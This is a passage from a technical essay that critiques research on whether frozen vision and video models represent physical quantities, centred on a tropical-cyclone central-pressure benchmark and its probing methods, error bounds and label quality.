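The decoded state Lz therefore differs from the true state by Lε, and the average error is at most ‖L‖ε̄, where ‖L‖ is the largest factor by which L can stretch a vector. Yao and colleagues call this static fidelity. In an invented example, if ‖L‖ is 0.5 and the residual averages at most 8, a linear readout can recover pressure with an average error of at most 4 hPa. The residual of 8 means little by itself, because multiplying every number in the representation by ten would raise it to 80 and lower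 ‖L‖ to 0.05, leaving the 4 hPa bound unchanged.

The next consequence, dynamic coherence, concerns change over time. Differentiating the definition and applying L gives

Lż = ẏ + LJẏ.

If the state never changes faster than K, the average error in the decoded rate of change is at most ‖L‖δ̄K. With ‖L‖ = 0.5, a variation δ̄ of 0.4 and a pressure that changes by at most 2 hPa an hour, the bound is 0.5 · 0.4 · 2 = 0.4 hPa an hour. The bound uses the same matrix L as before, so a researcher testing it should not fit a new probe to the changes.

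Finally, the decoded quantities should nearly satisfy the system's constraints, a property Yao and colleagues call manifold consistency. The true state satisfies P(y) = 0 exactly, so any violation comes from the error in the decoded state. If P changes by at most Λ for each unit of change in the state, the average violation is at most Λ‖L‖ε̄. With Λ = 1.5 and the same static error of 4, this bound is 6.

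Manifold consistency follows from static fidelity, so it adds no requirement when the state is already accurate. It can't replace static fidelity, because a readout that gives every storm the same physically possible pressure and wind would satisfy the constraint. The test is useful mainly for showing whether the errors in separate quantities are physically consistent with each other.

The storm constraint does not quite fit the definition. The balance of forces in a cyclone is

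V²/r + fV = (1/ρ) · ∂P/∂r,

where V is the wind speed at distance r from the centre, f is the Coriolis parameter, ρ is the density of the air, and P here means pressure. The equation involves latitude (through f), distance and the pressure gradient, none of which is in a state made up of central pressure and maximum wind. The bound on constraint violations therefore doesn't apply directly. Yao and colleagues note that no exact formula links central pressure and maximum wind, and they test an ordering between latitudes instead.

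### How much of the image the state has to explain

The definition excludes almost nothing because it sets no values for the limits ε̄ and δ̄. Even an encoder that gives every image the same representation satisfies the equation if the residual is z − Ay, which is bounded because storm pressures are bounded. A claim of structural isomorphism therefore needs a stated tolerance, preferably in physical units such as hPa.

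With a tight tolerance, the definition is too strict. The equation describes the whole representation, so the chosen state must account for nearly all of its variation. But two storms with the same pressure and wind can differ in cloud cover, orientation and symmetry, and a general-purpose encoder will represent these differences too. For example, a representation might contain only the exact pressure and a measure of cloud orientation with an average magnitude of 50. The residual is then 50 and ‖L‖ is 1, so the definition guarantees only that the pressure error is below 50 hPa, even though the actual error is zero.

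The probes don't have this problem because they measure only the difference between Lz and y. A better definition would limit the size of Lε instead of ε, so the representation could vary freely in directions that the readout ignores.

The bound on rates of change has a related gap because its derivation treats the residual as a function of the state alone. Under that assumption, the decoded pressure must be steady whenever pressure and wind are steady. Yao and colleagues illustrate a case in which the clouds spread and the decoded pressure moves by more than 30 hPa while the true pressure stays the same. Unless the wind changes sharply in that case, the residual must depend on the clouds as well as the state. The rate error then has a term for the movement of the clouds that the bound leaves out.

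Identifiability theory removes the leftover variation by counting everything visible as part of the state. *DSReg* (2026), a paper on models that predict representations, defines linear identifiability with a square, invertible matrix over all the latent variables. The encoder would then have to preserve the orientation of the clouds as faithfully as the pressure. According to *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), linear identifiability is necessary but not sufficient for faithful linear probing. That is true if the goal is to recover every variable, but a probe for pressure alone can be exact even if the encoder scrambles everything else.

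### The worst regime and the average

Yao and colleagues define the value of a probe by its worst regime:

V = min over readouts h of [max over regimes of the average error of h].

For each linear readout, one finds the regime with the largest average error, and V is the smallest such error that any readout achieves. In the experiments, however, they fit the readout by ridge regression, which minimises the error over all the training images together. The two methods can choose different readouts, as in this invented example with errors in hPa:

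| Readout | Moderate storms | Intense storms | Average, 95% moderate | Average, half moderate | Worst regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 4.4 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Minimising the average error selects readout A, even when half the images show intense storms, whereas the definition requires readout B. With a tolerance of 10 hPa, the representation passes, but a researcher who used A would report a failure. Using equal numbers of moderate and intense storms, as Yao and colleagues do, reduces this mismatch but does not remove it. A closer approximation would be to repeatedly raise the weight of whichever regime has the larger error and refit, until the worst error stops falling. If intense storms had 70% of the weight here, A's average error would be 9.6 hPa and the fit would switch to B.

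The worst-case rule also detects failures only in regimes that the researcher has separated. Suppose that 90% of intense storms have an error of 6 hPa and the most extreme 10% have an error of 30 hPa. The average error for the intense regime is then 8.4 hPa, which passes at the same tolerance. A researcher testing whether a model can distinguish 905 from 915 hPa needs a separate regime for storms near those pressures.

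### What a failure or a pass can mean

A representation can fail the linear test without losing any information. Suppose a storm's pressure deficit is how far its pressure falls below 1,010 hPa, and one number in the representation equals that deficit up to 30 hPa, then grows half as fast. A storm at 900 hPa has a deficit of 110, which the encoder records as 70. A linear readout that is exact for deficits up to 30 will estimate the pressure as 940 hPa, an error of 40, while a readout whose slope doubles at 30 will recover 900 exactly. This is not representation collapse, because the encoder has only changed the scale, but it does prevent a single linear readout from working for all storms.

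Saturation can also cause a failure, because the definition covers the whole path from the state to the representation. If storms at 905 and 915 hPa produced identical images and were equally common, any readout would be wrong by at least 5 hPa on average over the two, whichever encoder was used.

Passing these tests is not conclusive either, since Yao and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The conditions cover only what a readout can recover, not what the model uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a definition that also requires the network to use the information. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose "world model" is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network uses this world model if it computes the position from the camera image and then computes the motor commands from the position. The paper adds checks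 that the position is not there merely because of the data or the task.

### The intervention theorem

Yao and colleagues also derive a theorem about interventions. Suppose that someone sets the state to a chosen value, for example by lowering a simulated storm's pressure to 940 hPa, and then lets the system run. The theorem compares the true change in the state over the next t hours with the change in the decoded representation, and bounds the difference by

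static error + rate error · t.

With the numbers above, the bound after 24 hours is 4 + 0.4 · 24 = 13.6 hPa. They conclude that a representation that meets their conditions supports physically plausible predictions of what happens after an intervention.

The proof adds the initial error to the rate error accumulated over time. It assumes that the rate error stays below 0.4 hPa an hour at every moment, but the conditions limit only its average. If the rate error is zero for 90% of the images and 4 hPa an hour for the rest, the average is still 0.4. A storm that spends all 24 hours among the other 10% can then accumulate an error of up to 96 hPa instead of 9.6. An intervention may well produce such a storm, because it can create states that are rare in the archive.

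A more basic limitation is that the theorem uses the true evolution of the system. The "latent" state after 24 hours is the encoder's output for a new image of the real or simulated storm at that time, so errors cannot build up from one image to the next. Static fidelity already applies to that image. If the storm is still in a regime covered by the conditions, the average error in its decoded pressure is at most 4 hPa, whether after an hour or a week. The error in the change between two images is then at most 4 + 4 = 8 hPa, and after ten hours the theorem's bound is weaker than this.

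The theorem therefore says nothing about a model that predicts in its own latent space. Such a model starts from one representation, predicts the next, and uses its own prediction as the input for the step after that, so errors feed back. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with such models, bounds the error after T steps by

e · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)),

where e is the largest error in a single step and q is the largest factor by which the predictor can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose that each step is one hour and e is 0.8, which L turns into at most 0.4 hPa. Adding the static error of 4 hPa gives these bounds after 24 hours:

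| Magnification per step (q) | Bound on pressure error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.7 |
| 1.0 | 13.6 |
| 1.1 | 39.4 |

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes the same three patterns, in which the bound levels off, grows steadily or grows geometrically. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already derived a related bound for models that take their own predictions as input.

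When q is 1, the bound equals the 13.6 hPa from the intervention theorem, but that theorem's conditions don't include e or q. Neither quantity can be measured for image encoders such as DINOv3 and CLIP, because they have no predictor. V-JEPA 2 has one, so researchers could run the predictor forward from the representation of a storm, decode the result with L and compare it with the pressure that followed.

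### Testing how a model learns a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a trained model a small amount of data for a new task and observe how it generalises, instead of reading quantities from a fixed representation. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to pick when many fit the data. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to pick rules that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

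Their main test used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. It did this very well, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the value to predict was a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for new points on orbits. For two such points x and x′, the similarity score is

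I(x, x′) = −average over datasets of (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m is the copy trained on a given dataset. Points with similar states should score close to zero, and points with very different states should score much lower. As a standard of comparison, the team calculated the same score for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input.

The transformer's scores matched the oracle's poorly. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

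In a second test, the model had to predict the force of gravity on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁m₂/r². After training on the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the remaining forces badly. The researchers also trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). It recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a nearest-neighbour method that received the true state.

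The comparison with the oracle isn't entirely fair, because the oracle received the planets' masses and the transformer had little way of inferring them from the orbits. A planet's mass barely affects its own path around a much heavier star, and the simulation leaves out the pull between planets. Vafa and colleagues ran other tests that reduce this problem. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose paths reveal the ratio of the masses, and gave it two labelled points on each orbit. The results were still poor, and the resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

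### Boards that allow the same moves

The team also tested models trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game. The state is the position of the pieces, which a model has to work out from the moves. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on a few labelled games. One score measures how consistently the model treats games that reach the same position, and the other measures how well it separates different positions. Both are 1 for a perfect model and 0 for an uninformative one.

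A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for separating different positions. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, respectively. The trained model was worse at separating positions with the same legal moves (0.46) than positions with different legal moves (0.63). It had learned to predict moves, and for that purpose two positions with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable.

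A model that scores low on this test can still have learned something about the board from training. On a new task, deciding which player had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with a stronger inductive bias towards the state also do better on new tasks, but this evidence is mixed. An older type of network called an RNN ranked first among the five trained networks by the combined score in their main text, but was the least accurate of the five on all three new tasks.

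These sequence models received coordinates or moves, so none had to infer a state from an image. To adapt the test to storms, researchers could label a few images with an arbitrary function of pressure, train a copy of the encoder on them, and repeat this with many functions. Each copy should then make the same prediction for two storms of equal pressure whose clouds look different. Unlike a probe on a frozen encoder, this test changes the encoder's weights, so it measures both what the encoder already represents and how easily it learns to use pressure.

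### Kepler's description and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. A linear readout recovered the coordinates from the model's codes for the bins with an R² of 0.86. That imprecision makes it hard to calculate a distance to the sun, let alone a force.

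Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not throw the predictions off course. They then varied how many past positions the model could see:

| Past positions visible | Force (R² of linear probe) | Shape of the ellipse (R² of linear probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the model represents the force that Newton's theory uses to calculate the next step. Given 100, it represents the ellipse, as in Kepler's description, and predicts the orbit more accurately. Both descriptions are correct for a single planet orbiting a star. A researcher who probed only for force would conclude that the more accurate model had preserved less of the physics.

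The score of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks because the sun's pull had the same strength in every simulated system, so the force on the planet depended only on its current position, which the model received as input. Kutluozen and colleagues found that a linear probe on a wide untrained network can recover many smooth functions of the input, so an untrained transformer would be a useful control. A high score from that control would still not explain why the model with 100 positions scored lower, since that model also received the current position.

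Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which do not show whether the two-position model would also generalise to new tasks as Newtonian mechanics would. They acknowledge that a researcher using such probes must know in advance what to look for. Structural isomorphism likewise requires a researcher to choose the quantities in y, and the inductive-bias probe requires one to specify the state.

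## The tropical cyclone study

Yao and colleagues built a dataset called TC-Bench to find out whether frozen vision models can read a storm's central pressure from infrared satellite images, and whether they can still do so when the storm is very strong. They presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues (2026), in *TCBench*, describe a different benchmark with nearly the same name, for storm forecasts.)

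### How pressure shows in the clouds

In a cyclone, moist air spirals in over warm water and rises in the eyewall, the ring of deep cloud around the eye. As the air rises, its vapour condenses and releases heat, which lowers the surface pressure and so draws in more air. Many kilometres up, the rising air reaches the tropopause, a stable layer it can barely penetrate, and spreads outwards.

An infrared satellite measures the temperature of the highest surface in its view. The tops of tall clouds are very cold, so a strong storm appears as a cold ring around a warm eye. A colder ring generally goes with stronger rising air and a lower central pressure. But the tropopause limits how high the clouds can grow, and therefore how cold their tops can become. If the pressure keeps falling after the cloud tops reach that limit, the image may change very little.

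Meteorologists have estimated storm strength from such images since the 1970s with the Dvorak technique. *An Evaluation of Dvorak Technique-Based Tropical Cyclone Intensity Estimates* (Knaff, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps. An analyst locates the storm's centre, classifies the cloud pattern, takes measurements from the image and assigns a number from 1 to 8 in steps of 0.5. Rules limit how fast the number may change. The final figure is the current intensity (CI) number, and tables convert it to a wind speed and a central pressure. Most of the world's official storm centres had adopted the technique by the late 1980s. An automated version has since become the dominant method for real-time estimates, according to *Global versus Local* (2024).

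### The data and the models

TC-Bench covers 1980 to 2024. The storm records come from IBTrACS, an international archive, and the images from GridSat-B1, a uniform series with one infrared image every three hours. The raw data contain 3,928 storms. Yao and colleagues removed periods without both a wind and a pressure value, and discarded images with large gaps. Their cleaned table lists 2,601 storms in nine sets of agency records. The largest sets are Tokyo's (750 storms) and the American records for the Atlantic (485) and the eastern Pacific (448).

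Each image is 224 pixels square and covers about 1,800 km on a side, so a pixel is about 8 km wide. An eye 40 km across is only five pixels wide. DINOv3 divides each image into 196 patches, and an eye this size can fit inside one of them.

The pressures range from 872 to 1,024 hPa, with a mean of 989 and a standard deviation of 20.2. The boundary between moderate and intense storms is 980 hPa because eyes become common in infrared images at about that pressure.

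The main tests use six families of still-image models: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and MAE. The readout is a ridge regression on one summary vector per image. Each storm's images are either all in the training set or all in the test set. Most storms are moderate, so the researchers drew a set of 53,200 images with equal numbers from the moderate and intense regimes. They did not balance the number of storms, and the intense images probably come from fewer of them.

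### Where the pressures come from

Most of the pressures in the archive are themselves estimates from satellite images. Agencies publish a "best track" for each storm, a history that specialists reconstruct afterwards from all the evidence. The best evidence comes from aircraft that fly into the eye. Landsea and Franklin (2013), in *How 'Good' are the Best Tracks?*, report that aircraft data were available for about 30% of best-track times in the Atlantic, the only ocean basin with routine flights. Routine flights in the western Pacific ended in 1987.

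These figures suggest that aircraft measurements support roughly a tenth of the labels in TC-Bench. Atlantic storms make up 19% of the cleaned table, and the 30% of their records with aircraft support come to just under 6% of the table. Tokyo's storms from 1980 to 1987 add about 3% more, assuming that its storms are spread evenly over the years and that aircraft supported 60% of the records from that period. *Revisiting Koba's relationship to improve minimum sea-level pressure estimates* (Aizawa, Ito and Shimada, 2024) reports that 60% share for 50 strong typhoons of the 1980s. The remaining labels are based mainly on Dvorak analysis, with some data from other satellite instruments.

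Landsea and Franklin asked eleven American specialists to estimate the average error in their own best tracks. For central pressure, the estimates averaged about 3 hPa when aircraft had flown into the storm. With satellites alone, they averaged 6 hPa for tropical storms, 8 hPa for weaker hurricanes and 10 hPa for major ones. These are judgements, but comparisons with aircraft measurements give similar or larger errors. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, cites an average Dvorak error of 10 hPa in the north-west Pacific, with a standard deviation of 9 hPa. Pressures from the years of regular aircraft flights are more accurate. In *A pressure-based analysis of the historical western North Pacific tropical cyclone intensity*, Knapp, Knaff and colleagues compared several agencies' records with the aircraft data and found differences with a standard deviation of only 5 to 6 hPa.

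Tokyo converts the CI number to pressure with a formula that Aizawa and colleagues re-examined:

P = 1010.01 − 3.03·CI − 1.53·CI².

Pressure falls faster and faster as the number rises, so a small misreading of the clouds matters more in a strong storm:

| CI number | Pressure (hPa) | Drop over the next half step (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 993 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 981 | 7 |
| 5.0 | 957 | 10 |
| 7.0 | 914 | 13 |

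Yao and colleagues use storms at 905 and 915 hPa as their illustration, but these are less than one half step apart. Unless an aircraft measured both, the records can't reliably show which was stronger.

A network trained on these labels learns partly to imitate an analyst. A low error may mean that its estimates agree with the Dvorak technique rather than with the true pressure, and a high error may come from the label. Aizawa and colleagues found a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 13.0 hPa between Tokyo's formula and its calibration data. They reduced it to 9.3 hPa by using only records with aircraft support, re-reading the images and adding the storm's size, latitude, rate of development and surroundings. Two storms with the same CI number can therefore differ in pressure because of factors that the number does not include.

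### Transfer from one agency to another

Yao and colleagues trained the readout on the records of all agencies but one and tested it on the agency they had left out. They report strong performance in a chart but give no numbers in the text. This result would usually be taken as reassuring evidence that the models had learned something general about storms.

The agencies cover different oceans and follow different conventions, so the test does contain real changes. For a CI number of 3.5, for example, Tokyo's formula gives 981 hPa, while Dvorak's 1975 table for the north-west Pacific, reprinted in *An Evaluation of the Dvorak Technique for Estimating Tropical Cyclone Intensities*, gives 988 hPa.

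But the link between cloud pattern and pressure stays much the same across agencies, for two reasons. Yao and colleagues note that storms everywhere spend most of their time in the moderate range, so a change of agency hardly tests the extremes. The labels are also similar, because analysts at nearly all the agencies use versions of the Dvorak technique on the same kind of image. A model that had learned only to imitate a Dvorak analyst would transfer well from Tokyo to Réunion, whether or not it had learned anything about pressure.

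### Reading the pressure

The first of the three main tests measures how well the readout estimates pressure in each regime. The score is the absolute error divided by the "global" standard deviation of pressure. If "global" refers to the whole archive, which has a standard deviation of 20.2 hPa, a score of 0.5 is an error of about 10 hPa.

Errors and outliers were larger for intense storms in every family of still-image models. This was also true when the researchers averaged the patches instead of using the summary vector. They also tried more flexible readouts on DINOv3, the best still-image model under the linear readout. Finally, they tested three video models: V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and X-CLIP, which learns from video and text.

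| Model and readout | Moderate | Intense | Moderate (hPa) | Intense (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.235 | 0.334 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| X-CLIP | 0.251 | 0.353 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| VideoMAE | 0.333 | 0.434 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| DINOv3, small neural network | 0.382 | 0.473 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| DINOv3, transformer readout | 0.284 | 0.503 | 5.7 | 10.2 |

The last two columns assume the archive's standard deviation. On that assumption, V-JEPA 2's estimates for intense storms differ from the labels by 6.7 hPa, which is less than the 8 to 10 hPa by which American specialists estimate their own satellite-only labels differ from the true pressure. The model can be this close to the labels only because it and the analyst work from similar images.

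The gap between the regimes is real, but it could arise without a failure in the encoder. Pressures in this archive span 108 hPa among intense storms and 44 hPa among moderate ones, so there is more room for error on the intense storms. If the standard deviation were 8 hPa among moderate storms and 17 hPa among intense ones (invented but plausible figures), and the pressures were roughly normally distributed, always guessing the regime's average would give errors of about 6.4 and 13.6 hPa. V-JEPA 2 would improve on that guess by a quarter for moderate storms and by half for intense ones. On this measure it would do better on the intense storms, which would reverse the conclusion.

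The curve in Tokyo's formula has a similar effect. A model whose estimates from the clouds were off by half a step at every intensity would be wrong by 6 hPa near 990 hPa and by 10 hPa near 950, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for V-JEPA 2 is 1.4. The three video models also have nearly the same gap, between 0.099 and 0.102, although their overall accuracy differs considerably. The gaps would probably vary more if each encoder were losing information in its own way, so a common cause in the labels or the images seems at least as likely.

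The two DINOv3 readouts are better evidence for Yao and colleagues' view. Replacing the small network with a transformer reduced the error on moderate storms by a quarter, from 0.382 to 0.284, but did not reduce the error on intense storms (0.473 and 0.503, with standard deviations of 0.033 and 0.022 over three runs). A wider range of pressures can't easily explain why the more flexible readout extracted extra information only about moderate storms. The remaining alternative is overfitting. If the intense images come from few storms, a flexible readout can memorise those storms and gain nothing on new ones. Refitting with equal numbers of storms in both regimes would show whether this happened.

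### Following changes over time

The second test applies the same readout to images taken three hours apart and compares the change in estimated pressure with the recorded change. The error was steady for moderate storms, rose sharply below 980 hPa and spiked below 920 hPa.

This score is an absolute error, not adjusted for how fast the storms were changing. If moderate storms typically change by 1 hPa in three hours and intense ones by 3 hPa, a readout that always predicts no change will have errors of 1 and 3 hPa. Yao and colleagues do not report that baseline, so the rise in error could partly reflect faster changes in strong storms. Part of the rise also repeats the first test's result, because the error in a change is the difference between the errors on two images. If both errors grow by 40% and remain equally correlated, the error in the change also grows by 40%.

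The recorded changes are also unreliable at this time scale. Agencies commonly report pressure every six hours, and Yao and colleagues filled the gaps by linear interpolation, so the two three-hour changes within each six-hour gap are identical. Landsea and Franklin explain that American specialists deliberately smooth the best tracks and typically leave out variations shorter than a day. The Dvorak rules also limit how quickly a storm's estimated intensity may increase. Kitabatake, Kato and Tokuno (2018), in *Reexamination of the Relationship between Central Pressure of Tropical Cyclones*, compared Tokyo's conversion table with aircraft data and concluded that it is sound on average but misses short-term changes.

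Typhoon Lan in October 2017 shows how far off an estimated change can be. Aizawa and colleagues describe two flights that dropped instruments into the storm 18 hours apart. Estimates from Tokyo's formula were 935 hPa and then 915 hPa, so the storm seemed to be strengthening quickly. The instruments measured 925 hPa and then 930 hPa, so it was weakening slightly. A model that matched these measurements would have appeared badly wrong if it were tested against the formula's estimates.

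In one case, the clouds spread while the pressure stayed constant, yet the estimate moved by more than 30 hPa. Smoothing can't plausibly explain this, and it looks like a real response to the change in the clouds. But Yao and colleagues present the case as an illustration and don't say how often such jumps occur.

### Pressure and wind together

The third test asks whether separate estimates of pressure and wind fit together. Because the Coriolis force is weaker near the equator, a storm at low latitude should have stronger winds than one at high latitude with the same central pressure. The test compares storms of similar pressure below 15° and above 25° of latitude and takes the difference between their average winds, ΔV. The score is the relative error in that difference,

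|ΔV − ΔV̂| / ΔV,

where ΔV̂ comes from the winds that the model estimates. It was about 20% for moderate storms and 55% for intense ones. In the records, the difference for intense storms is about 15 knots (a knot is roughly half a metre per second). The model got the direction right but underestimated the size, so an error of 55% means that it found about 7 knots.

The Coriolis force can explain only a small part of those 15 knots. For a wind of 50 m/s at 40 km from the centre, the centrifugal term V²/r is 0.0625 m/s², while the Coriolis term fV is 0.0013 m/s² at 10° of latitude and 0.0036 m/s² at 30°. With the same pressure gradient, moving the storm from 10° to 30° lowers the wind by less than 1 m/s, or about 2 knots. The force matters more in the outer parts of a storm, where the winds curve less, but most of the difference probably has other causes. One, which Yao and colleagues mention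 in their derivation, is that storms tend to be larger at higher latitudes.

Record-keeping is another likely cause. The basic Dvorak technique uses a single CI number to derive both wind and pressure, at any latitude. Differences between latitudes then have to come from aircraft data, contrasts between agencies, or newer formulas that take latitude as an input, such as the one American specialists have used since 2010. Knapp and colleagues show that when the US Joint Typhoon Warning Center changed its formula in 2007, the wind corresponding to 920 hPa in its records rose from about 120 to 140 knots, which is more than the whole difference the test measures.

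A model could also pass this test by using a visual cue. The satellite images use a grid of latitude and longitude, which stretches a storm sideways by about 15% at 30° compared with the equator. A readout that responded to this stretching could separate the latitudes without any knowledge of the forces. If the readout cannot tell the latitudes apart well, shrinkage towards the mean will narrow the gap between them. The rise in the error from 20% to 55% shows that the wind estimates match the records less closely in strong storms, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has learned the balance of forces.

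### Signs of collapse

To explain these errors, Yao and colleagues studied the representations produced by a mid-sized DINOv3 model. They sorted the images into narrow pressure bins, each with at least 500 images.

One measure counts how many directions the representations in a bin really use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the participation ratio is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

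If four directions each have variance 4, d is 16²/64 = 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is still 16, but d is 256/172, or about 1.5, because the images differ mostly along one direction. In DINOv3, this effective dimension fell by about 60% in the intense bins. The average distance between representations within a bin also fell.

Yao and colleagues interpret this as representation collapse. But storms in the same bin have nearly the same pressure, so they differ mostly in other ways, such as the orientation of their clouds. A representation that contained only pressure would be ideal for reading pressure, and it would have almost no spread within a bin. Less spread can also make bins easier to tell apart. If the averages of the 905 and 915 hPa bins lie 1 unit apart, the two groups overlap heavily when each has a spread of 2 and hardly at all when each has a spread of 0.5.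 The useful measure is the distance between bins relative to the spread within them.

A different plot, of the whole dataset's largest principal component against pressure, comes closer to this. The component changes steadily with pressure among moderate storms and much less among intense ones. In the full dataset, images at one extreme of the component show diffuse clouds, and those at the other show well-organised spirals. When the researchers repeated the analysis for storms below 950 hPa, the images at both extremes had similar eyes and eyewalls despite large differences in pressure. This supports their view that the main differences DINOv3 represents among strong storms are not differences in strength. However, other components may carry information about pressure, and a readout can use those too.

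The number of storms matters here too. When the sample is small, the participation ratio comes out too low, at roughly

1 / (1/d + 1/n)

for n independent examples. Suppose the true effective dimension is 30 in two bins of 500 images. If one bin holds 500 unrelated images, the measured value is about 28. If the other holds 25 nearly identical images of each of 20 storms, it is about 12. That is a fall of nearly 60% with no change in the encoder. Real images of a storm vary more than this, so the example exaggerates the effect, but the strongest bins must contain relatively few storms.

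Yao and colleagues computed these measures only on DINOv3's output, not on the raw pixels. Strong storms look more alike than weak ones. If the pixels show the same 60% drop, the encoder has only preserved a similarity already in the images.

### Networks trained on storms

As the most direct control, Yao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, from scratch to estimate pressure from single images. On intense storms outside its training data, it had a mean error of 0.4 and a median error of 0.3. They describe this as consistently better than the frozen still-image models, and conclude that the images still contain the information but the frozen encoders do not preserve it in a usable form.

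The comparison is flawed because the two errors use different units. The ResNet's error is a fraction of the standard deviation on its own evaluation set, which contained only intense storms. If that standard deviation were 17 hPa, an invented figure, an error of 0.4 would be 6.8 hPa. The best DINOv3 result on intense storms in the table is 0.473 of 20.2 hPa, or 9.5 hPa. The ResNet would be worse than DINOv3 only if the standard deviation for its intense storms were above 24 hPa, which is unlikely. Its advantage is therefore probably real.

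The ResNet has no clear advantage over V-JEPA 2, whose error is 6.7 hPa. V-JEPA 2 is ahead even on the published scores, at 0.334 against 0.4. V-JEPA 2 received a clip and the ResNet only one frame, so a network trained on clips might beat them both. So far, the control suggests that DINOv3 loses some information about strong storms, or stores it in a form that these readouts can't use, but it gives no such evidence about the best video model.

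Networks trained to estimate storm intensity have a longer history. *Uncertainty Aware Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Estimation from Satellite Data* (2024) describes a 2017 network, trained on about 25,000 infrared images, that improved on the automated Dvorak technique. *Tropical Cyclone Wind Field Diagnosis with Image-to-Image Models* tested recent networks that estimate how far strong winds extend from the centre, and errors were lowest for Category 5, the top class of hurricane. This may be because such storms are well organised and have clear patterns for a network to learn. Each model was tested on only 83 or 84 Category 5 images, about 5% of its test set, and the researchers urge caution. Wind field size is a different quantity from central pressure, but the result shows that errors don't have to grow with intensity for every quantity.

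Knaff and colleagues compared human analysts' Dvorak estimates with 2,003 Atlantic records supported by aircraft data. Above about 125 knots, the analysts underestimated the wind and were poor at telling strong Category 4 storms from Category 5. The researchers think one reason may be that the tropopause over the Atlantic is rarely cold enough for the cloud pattern that the highest Dvorak numbers require. The images may therefore limit how well any method can estimate the intensity of the strongest storms.

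But the estimates were most accurate, relative to storm strength, between 90 and 125 knots. Tokyo's formula converts the corresponding CI numbers, 5.0 to 6.5, to pressures of about 957 to 926 hPa, well inside the intense regime. A single boundary at 980 hPa therefore groups storms whose intensity analysts estimate well with storms whose intensity they estimate badly.

### A re-analysis that could decide

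The study's central warning holds despite these objections. Good performance on average, or on another agency's storms, does not show how well a model will do on the strongest storms, where every frozen model that Yao and colleagues tested made larger errors in hPa. There is also fair evidence that DINOv3 misses something about strong storms that a small trained network can detect. The claim that the models rely on visual shortcuts goes further than the evidence, because the study doesn't identify a particular cue or test what happens when one changes.

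The most useful next step would be to restrict the test to storms with aircraft measurements. This seems feasible, since about 385 records (19%) in Knaff and colleagues' sample came from major hurricanes. Researchers could run four methods on the same storms: the frozen encoders, a network trained from scratch on the same images, the Dvorak estimates, and a fixed guess at the average of each pressure range. They would report errors in hPa separately for each pressure range, perhaps 20 hPa wide, and count storms instead of images.

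If the trained network or the analysts can rank storms below 920 hPa and the frozen encoders can't, the encoders have lost information or stored it in a form the readout can't use. If all the methods do equally badly there, the images are probably saturated at this resolution. If the frozen encoders improve on the fixed guess by about the same proportion in every pressure range, they have no special weakness in extremes, and their larger errors on extreme storms come from the wider spread of pressures.

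It would take little extra work to compute the participation ratio on pixels, with one image per storm in each bin, and to compare storms of equal pressure with and without a clear eye. The second comparison would directly test for reliance on the eye. Ground radar may offer better labels for changes over time than the best tracks do. Shimada, of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute, describes a system that derives central pressure every five minutes from the winds that a single radar measures. Its estimates differ from Tokyo's best tracks by about 8 hPa, and it doesn't use infrared images. It works only within range of a coastal radar, so it would cover a small part of the archive.

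## Evidence from other rare and extreme conditions

The cyclone study does not show how much of the error on strong storms comes from the encoder and how much from the images, the labels and the small number of such storms. Any of these can also limit estimates of other physical quantities, and in some cases the source of the error is easier to identify.

### Fires and tall trees

Satellites estimate the intensity of a fire from its infrared radiation, often at wavelengths near 4 micrometres, where flames stand out from the ground. Every detector has a maximum reading. Suppose a detector reaches its maximum when it views a surface at 370 kelvin (K), about 97 °C, and the ground is at 300 K. By Planck's law of thermal radiation, flames at 1,000 K bring a pixel to the maximum once they cover about 0.2% of it. In a pixel 375 m across, that is about the area of a tennis court, so a fire of that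 size and one ten times as large give the same reading.

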